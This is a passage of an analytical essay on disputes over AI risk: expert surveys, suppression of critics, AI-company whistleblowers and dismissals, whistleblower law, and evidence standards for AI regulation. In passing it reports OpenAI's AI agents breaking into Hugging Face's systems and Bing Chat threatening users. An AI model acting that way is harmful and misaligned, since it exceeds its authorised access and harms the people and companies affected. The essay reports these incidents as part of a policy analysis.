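Yampolskiy also argues that people whose salaries and share options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product needs regulation, and he recalls what tobacco and oil companies told the public. This conflict of interest is a fair reason to check their claims. But financial interest does not reliably lead to denial. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that three heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build the technology. Critics of the warners suspect self-interest in such warnings too. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* accuses narratives about superintelligence of performing "very intentional political work".

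Warners can have conflicts of interest even if they don't run a company. In his acknowledgements, Yampolskiy admits that as a safety researcher he would benefit if his field flourished. He considers both sides biased and suggests that impartial juries of scientists from other fields could evaluate the evidence for particular claims. The idea is sensible, but the jurors would be the kind of non-experts whose views he wants us to discount.

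### Deniers, sceptics and "AI weenies"

Yampolskiy usefully distinguishes denying risks from AI systems already in use from doubting risks from future ones. He calls the first "pure denialism", but accepts the word "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and no such system exists to test. Someone who denies all harm from current systems is contradicting evidence, since people can already document a biased hiring program or an automated fraud, while someone who doubts that a future system will seek power is disputing a prediction.

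He doesn't keep to this distinction. Right after describing deniers as people who reject any concern, including about systems in use, he gives the 2009 panel as an example. But the panel had a subgroup on near-term problems, which wanted more research on privacy and on the criminal use of AI, so by his own definition its members were sceptics. He also counts as deniers people who accept the science but don't act on it, which would include almost everyone. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, instead define a denialist as someone who dismisses the dangers, and a sceptic as someone who accepts that AI could do harm but doubts how much. This is clearer, but they then classify the sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they assume the sceptics are wrong before examining what they say.

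Warners have also received plenty of abuse. The terms Yampolskiy lists include "luddite", "paranoid", "fearmongers", "crypto-religious", "quasi-sociopathic", "AI weenies" and "mental masturbation". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave "alarmists" about AI its annual Luddite Award. Much of this resembles what Rachel Carson's critics said about her, and it is equally irrelevant to whether the danger is real. But Yampolskiy's list mixes insults with criticism. Calling an argument "vacuous" or "unrealistic" is legitimate if the critic explains why, and a warner who treats every harsh word as abuse may miss the explanation.

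Calling sceptics "deniers" does similar damage. Like the other marks of denialism, the label is informative only once somebody has established what the person is denying.

### Whose consensus?

Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", adapting a definition of climate change denial. His evidence for a consensus is open letters with thousands of signatures, an industry coalition and new research centres at leading universities. These show that many people wanted AI to be safe and thought the problem deserved funding, but not that the signatories expected a catastrophe.

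Elsewhere he writes that AI safety began outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. To the objection that most of them aren't worried, he replies that "you don't get to vote on reality", and notes that most geologists once rejected continental drift. This is true, and Kelsey or Patterson could have said the same. But he can't consistently treat a majority of AI researchers as irrelevant and call people deniers for disagreeing with a consensus. He also quotes an earlier paper that refers to the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", which more accurately describes what he had in 2021.

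Agreement within that community was weak evidence by Miller's standards, because neither the people nor the evidence varied enough. Safety researchers had mostly chosen the subject because they were already worried, and their case about superintelligence relied heavily on reasoning about systems nobody had built. Climate scientists could at least compare their models with measured temperatures. The warners might still have been right, but sceptics weren't rejecting anything comparable to the evidence on smoking.

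### Have the sceptics read the literature?

Yampolskiy thinks many sceptics have never read the main books on AI risk, or know only weak versions of the arguments. He finds it hard to believe that a "sharp mind" could study the best of this work and remain unconvinced, so he recommends educating them. The 2009 panel had also recommended education, but it wanted AI researchers to reassure everyone else.

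In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested part of this claim. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent (111) responded, and 87 of them reached the final third of the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the results for the safety terms.

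| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Giving AI the goals people would choose if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

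The abstract states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. This exaggerates their ignorance, because in the body of the paper 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in this belief, and most of the disagreement must come from something else.

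A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard term for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data, though many of them had presumably done it. And 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about that term. At least 14 per cent therefore seem to have accepted the idea without knowing the term.

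Field suggests that some scepticism stems from unfamiliarity, but concern may instead lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. He also had respondents read a short text and then rate the same statements again. Some got a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and others got a *WIRED* article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for studying a subject, and the groups were so small that Field could only have detected a large effect. His experiment therefore provides little evidence that education reduces scepticism, but it doesn't rule that out.

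The small sample matters even more when Field compares professions. The average scores he reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so they can hardly represent safety researchers in general.

Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so disqualifying people for ignorance of the other side's work would exclude some warners too. It would be better to ask whether a particular argument overlooks a published answer, since this can be checked without testing anyone's knowledge of technical terms.

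### Agreement about work and disagreement about odds

In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent may think that newspapers exaggerate the risk and still want many more people working on the problem.

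Support for safety work is therefore not evidence that experts expect a disaster. In 2023, many leading researchers and company heads signed the best-known statement on the subject, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gave no probability. Field's statement about concern doesn't specify a danger. When he asked about misconceptions, some respondents worried more about unethical companies or slow damage to society than about AI acting on its own. Others thought people were too quick to rule out catastrophe.

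Experts who give probabilities disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, ranging from 0 per cent for Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100 per cent for Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. These are individual guesses rather than survey results, and they come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The much larger AI Impacts survey is a better guide to what ordinary researchers think. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent of its respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent.

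Part of the spread comes from how people combine their guesses. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argues that every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of events and fails if any link does. With four links, each 90 per cent likely to hold, the chance of catastrophe is 66 per cent. At 50 per cent per link, it is only 6 per cent. Yampolskiy replies in effect that there are many chains, including one in which somebody builds a dangerous system on purpose. With ten independent routes to catastrophe at 6 per cent each, the chance of at least one happening is 46 per cent. The routes wouldn't be independent, since one good safety method could block several of them, but two people can still reach very different numbers for the same technology without either making an arithmetic mistake.

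Yampolskiy tries to avoid the question of probability by suggesting that even the tiniest risk, multiplied by the "infinite value of the Universe", counts against scepticism. But he also says that safe superintelligence could solve every other threat to humanity's existence, and by the same reasoning even a tiny chance of that would be just as good a reason to hurry. Probabilities matter when we have to decide how much to spend or what to forbid.

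The experts surveyed thus agreed fairly broadly that catastrophic risks deserve attention, but had no consensus about how likely they are. The agreement may be weaker than it looks, because people interested in safety were probably more willing to answer Field's email. He also warns that findings only a few years old may already be invalid, given how quickly AI and opinions about it change. His paper appeared in February 2025, so his respondents had not seen any systems released since.

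### "Democratising Risk"

Surveys and published papers also miss people who keep quiet. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising research on existential risk, the study of threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", built moral values into its analysis of risk. They said that people reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, and that a fair decision process should reflect that. Much of the field's money and many of its researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

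Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) went through 28 versions and had more than 20 reviewers, according to the post announcing it. The pair chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Many reviewers were helpful, but others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, mainly because they feared it would offend donors. Cremer recalls in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that some thought the institutions she and Kemp worked for might vanish. The two also felt that reviewers demanded far stronger proof from them than from people with more orthodox views. Others thanked them privately but didn't want their names connected with the criticism.

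Several funders replied under the post within days. One said the paper wouldn't count against Cremer and Kemp in any funding decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the field's largest donor. Others offered to pay for more criticism of the same kind. Cremer and Kemp had said they didn't know whether the fears were justified, and nothing in these replies suggests that a funder had threatened anyone. But researchers who expect punishment will censor themselves even if nobody intends to punish them. The funders' public reassurances were helpful, but they would have helped more if they had come before the paper's 28th version.

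Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. One commenter complained that it asserted several points without arguing for them and ignored the standard case for slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The commenter thought it reasonable for someone to lose funding over bad criticism, but conceded that people who hold the orthodox view find it hard to tell bad criticism from unorthodox criticism. Another replied that funders should not make money conditional on agreement. Someone else objected that an animal rights charity may prefer applicants who care about animals.

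Charities may decline to fund work they disagree with, and nobody has a right to a grant. But a few donors who pay for most of a field have more influence than one charity among hundreds, and their refusal to fund someone can amount to excluding them from the field. In any case, the reviewers who worried about donors were not claiming that the paper was wrong. If it was as weak as the commenter thought, they could have published a reply.

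Mainstream AI researchers have put similar pressure on warners. Yampolskiy reports that after he and Federico Pistono wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about the paper's possible effect on AI research funding. He also says that one reason people give for staying out of the debate is fear that important AI researchers will get angry and retaliate.

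This kind of silence makes a community look more united than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers accept the usual view and 40 reject it, but half of those 40 say nothing. Anyone who counts the published opinions will find 60 for and 20 against, and conclude that 75 per cent accept it.

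## From 2020: objectors inside AI companies

The reviewers who tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper feared their field would lose grants. People who object from inside an AI company can lose their jobs, and sometimes shares worth far more than a year's pay. They also see test results and security failures that outsiders don't, so they are well placed to notice dangers. AI companies rarely admit to removing someone for objecting. They have usually said that the person did poor work, was disloyal or leaked secrets, and any of these charges can be true even if the objection is correct.

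### Timnit Gebru and the publication bar

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics research team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, she wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous collections of it. They objected to making these models ever larger because training used a lot of energy, nobody could check such large collections for racist and sexist text, and readers would mistake fluent sentences for understanding. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

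Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and how, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. On 2 December Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity efforts. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said she had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased.

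Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that its reviewers normally checked for company secrets, not gaps in the references. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had told researchers on at least one paper to strike a positive tone. When a company enforces a publication standard mainly against criticism of its own products, readers can learn little about a paper's quality from whether it met that standard.

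The paper passed a conference's peer review and appeared in March 2021, but it contained at least one wrong number. Gebru and her colleagues had repeated a published estimate that developing one model released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Later in 2021 Google researchers, including Dean, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate was nearly 90 times too high. The outsiders who made the estimate lacked details of Google's hardware and methods. Dean's complaint about energy therefore had some merit, but Google could have supplied the right figure. Withdrawing the paper would also have suppressed its arguments about bias and unchecked text, which the correction doesn't affect.

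### Helen Toner and the duty of a director

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, sat on the board of the non-profit organisation that controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The board's stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable by giving something up. They praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for delaying its chatbot Claude, and wrote that ChatGPT's release had appeared to spur "frantic corner-cutting".

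According to the New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. He said that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and that it was harmful while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said that Altman had misled other directors to push her off the board.

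At an ordinary company, Altman's complaint would be persuasive, because directors are supposed to protect the company's interests. But a director whose duty is to humanity has a reason to speak up if she thinks a product launch is making a whole industry careless. It is fair to criticize her for not raising the concern with the board first, but that doesn't affect whether she was right.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner resigned as part of the settlement. The paper had contributed to a quarrel, but she left only after losing a fight for control of the company. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about product safety. OpenAI did not publish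 the full review, so outsiders can't check how much the paper mattered.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the alleged leak

Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI more capable than people. After a security incident, he gave some board members a memo calling the company's protection against theft by foreign governments "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information.

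In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about safety and security preparations. He had removed what he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as common practice. According to him, OpenAI objected to its mention of planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had told him it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the security memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

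The following month, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. Aschenbrenner's worry about security had a basis, but the breach doesn't show whether he broke a rule. He admits sending the document, and nobody has published it. His explanation would be much more convincing if OpenAI had let other employees share similar documents without punishment, but outsiders would need the company's disciplinary records to check whether it had.

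### Exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

A company can keep critics quiet without dismissing them if it persuades employees to stay silent after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing.

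Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and that Altman had signed, though he may have signed them without reading closely. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

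These terms applied to any criticism, true or false, so OpenAI couldn't defend them by pointing to something wrong with a particular objection. They also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees rarely complained about OpenAI because they were satisfied or because they had signed them.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

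1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money or shares that someone has earned.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with the public and with those same bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
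4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline. AI companies have serious reasons for confidentiality. A competitor that learns how a company trained its model can copy the method without paying for the research. Publishing a security weakness may help someone steal the model, and a detailed account of how a model assisted with a biological weapon could help someone make one. Employees may also write less frankly about risks if they expect colleagues to publish their words.

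These are good reasons to keep particular facts secret, but not to stop a former employee from saying she thinks the company is careless. The signatories accepted most of the case for secrecy and asked for an exception only in the fourth principle. That principle is the hardest to defend because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed, and she may misjudge both the danger and what is safe to publish. Without the exception, though, a company could ignore a warning and then punish the person for repeating it. The independent organisation in the second principle would reduce the need for such disclosures, because someone outside the company could examine the secret evidence without publishing it.

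### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the accusation. The timing is suspicious, but people who raise safety concerns can also commit misconduct, and the public record doesn't show whether she did.

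Other objectors left by choice. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed a deal between Google and the Pentagon that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative before announcing his resignation in July. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding. Both may be correct, because a company can sincerely oppose a use of its technology without a contract that prevents it.

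Also in July, employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which two employers endorsed. The endorsements presumably made the letter safer to sign, so it is a weaker test of how companies treat dissent than Turner's petition, which Google's leadership did not adopt.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He also claimed that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sounded calmer in public than in private. A publicity campaign followed his resignation.

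Anthropic had not dismissed Coxon, and some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that another research lead at Anthropic backed Coxon in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people had resigned with similar warnings before, but without such support from key staff who stayed.

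These replies confirm what some senior people at Anthropic believe, but agreement among safety researchers is weak evidence of the danger. Coxon said that current models pose no risk of extinction. His main disagreement with his colleagues was about what to do. By his account, Anthropic's staff think they must build the technology because nobody else will do it responsibly. A careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead, but every company can claim to be the only responsible one, which can't be true of all of them.

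Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that such warnings can't be marketing, because AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage staff from discussing extinction. He points out that a set of interviews on the subject by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, features mostly former employees. That could reflect pressure on current staff, but people who fear extinction are also more likely to quit. The public replies to Coxon suggest that the pressure at Anthropic has limits.

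Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. Sky News Arabia reports that he urged AI companies to learn from how other industries handle safety.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They say this was a pretext for punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.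 Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing company secrets and has invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing.

The three also published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations, so the open dispute is about what the three did, not about policy. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) shows how quickly critics sided with the people OpenAI dismissed. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, so its employees had legitimate reasons to talk to those organisations. To judge the dismissals, outsiders would need to know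 what information the three passed on, if any, and whether OpenAI had authorised it.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower law gives people in these positions little help. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal law protecting warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. Other federal laws protect private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports that someone broke the law, though an AI company can do something dangerous that no law forbids.

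California's SB 53, a safety law for developers of the most capable AI models, has filled part of this gap since 1 January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The table's third column describes the U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which is not yet law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
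|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's rules for these developers | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI |
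| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or certain colleagues with power to act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to act |
| Lawful but dangerous practices | Included if the risk is catastrophic | Included only if they defeat the purpose of the rules | Included |

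Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chatbot that harmed 10,000 users one at a time would not qualify. The safety executive's concerns about children probably would not qualify either, although the federal bill might cover them as a danger to public health.

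European law protects employees who report breaches of the law, and the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law, which an employee can report. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But most employees of the large American companies work in the United States and would usually have to rely on American law.

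None of these rules requires the whistleblower to be right. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the federal test as good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is stricter because someone can sincerely believe something absurd. SB 53 similarly requires "reasonable cause". This seems the right standard, and it would have protected a warning like Kelsey's about thalidomide even if the drug had turned out to be safe.

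SB 53 also partly shifts the burden of proof. According to FindLaw, an employee must first show that a violation of the whistleblower section more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that dismissed a whistleblower for mishandling information would therefore need records of what she did, and probably of how it treated others who did the same. When courts decide whether to temporarily block retaliation, they must also consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

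The federal bill would allow reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures. He introduced the bill in May 2025, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

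Congress could also weaken California's existing whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a proposal to override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the proposal's sponsors, says federal rules would replace California's frontier safety law. An early draft of the package included whistleblower protections, so the effect on employees depends on the final text.

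Grassley's bill would not give employees everything the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. Neither the bill nor SB 53 protects someone who goes to a newspaper or posts a warning online, so neither would by itself stop a company from paying former employees not to criticise it in public. They also don't include independent research organisations among those an employee may tell. If OpenAI did dismiss Balesni for talking to outside evaluators, the federal bill would not have protected those conversations.

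## From 2023: how much evidence AI rules should need, and who bears the risk

When a whistleblower reports a danger, officials still have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. Californians argued about this in 2024, when the state legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had published an outline in September 2023. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electricity grid, and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

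### SB 1047 and the demand for observed harm

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to put the bill aside for further study. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that developers did not yet have standard tests to determine with confidence whether a model might cause a catastrophe.

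Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He called the risks well documented and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves warned that their models could help people with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

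Lofgren looked for evidence that the harm had happened, while Wiener looked for evidence that competent people expected it. A developer who lists a threat as possible hasn't measured it, so Wiener's evidence was weaker than "well documented" suggests. But if officials must see mass casualties before they act, they will act too late to prevent them.

Lofgren's point about tests was stronger, because requiring companies to run a test is of little use if the test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Wiener replied that the federal standards institute had published draft guidance, and that the largest developers had already promised governments that they would run such tests. Those promises made it hard for the companies to call testing impossible, but didn't show that the tests worked.

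According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the bill's opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress. An industry coalition went further than Lofgren in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to kill large numbers of people. Wiener noted that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the state's other AI bills, which dealt with deepfakes, discrimination and other harms that Lofgren considered proven. A lack of observed harm therefore can't have been these companies' only objection to the AI bills, though they may have had good objections to particular ones.

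Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". This sounds like Lofgren's argument, but he also agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected more to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as an expensive one, and that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model.

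In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that rules should rest on "empirical data". In a press release from California Senate District 11, Wiener rejected any implication that the bill had no empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's two criticisms are compatible, since a cost threshold can include harmless models and leave out dangerous ones.

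### The case for a high threshold

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers made a more careful case for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because a law might otherwise do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal". They wanted governments to act in the meantime, and recommended research on the risks, more openness from developers, early-warning tests and reports of harm after release.

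They also proposed a blueprint that would match specific conditions, such as a model capability or a demonstrated harm, with a policy response. This is the best idea in the article, because people who disagree about whether AI will ever help a novice make a weapon can still agree now on what to do if a test shows that it does. Agreeing on a written threshold beforehand also makes it harder to raise the threshold after the evidence arrives.

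Bommasani and his co-authors wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. If 1 in 1,000 people who try to make a certain poison succeed with a search engine, and 3 in 1,000 succeed with an AI model, the marginal risk is 2 in 1,000. The other 1 in 1,000 would have succeeded without the model.

The answer depends on what each model is compared with, though. If each new model raises the success rate by a fifth over the previous one, a company can truthfully report a small increase ten times in a row, even though the rate ends up about six times as high as at the start. Comparing every model with a search engine avoids this.

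Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Existing systems will soon include last year's AI, so the baseline for his comparison could shift. He also doesn't say who must do the research, and the Kehoe rule went wrong over leaded petrol because it left the same question open.

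Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection to acting on catastrophic risk. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. They conclude that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative numbers. They have a point, since experts' estimates differ enormously and nobody has a track record.

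But a government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a guess. Anyone who considers a missed hazard ten times as bad as a false alarm, and still decides against restriction, is implicitly assuming that the chance of harm is below 1 in 11. If nobody can estimate the probability, that is a reason to prefer measures that impose little burden and make sense over a wide range of probabilities, not a reason to favour the sceptics' guess over the warners'.

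People who ask for evidence also disagree about which harms have enough. Lofgren thought the evidence of discrimination by AI was ample. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, who called rules against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. Neither Lofgren nor Helberg said how much evidence would be enough.

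### Missing evidence as a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they think policy based only on the evidence we happen to have will neglect some risks, partly because companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it arose, so other researchers couldn't learn from it.

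Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, yet the model may still associate that group with worse jobs. An earlier study found that many tests of whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured how capable the systems were. And a clean record may mean little if failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it in 1986. If each flight had a 1 in 4 chance of disaster, nine successes would still happen about 8 per cent of the time, so the record couldn't have ruled out a risk that high by the usual 5 per cent standard.

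They also argue that companies facing regulation produce much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani has since proposed that the same conference lead the effort to work out what scientists agree on. It has the expertise but would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

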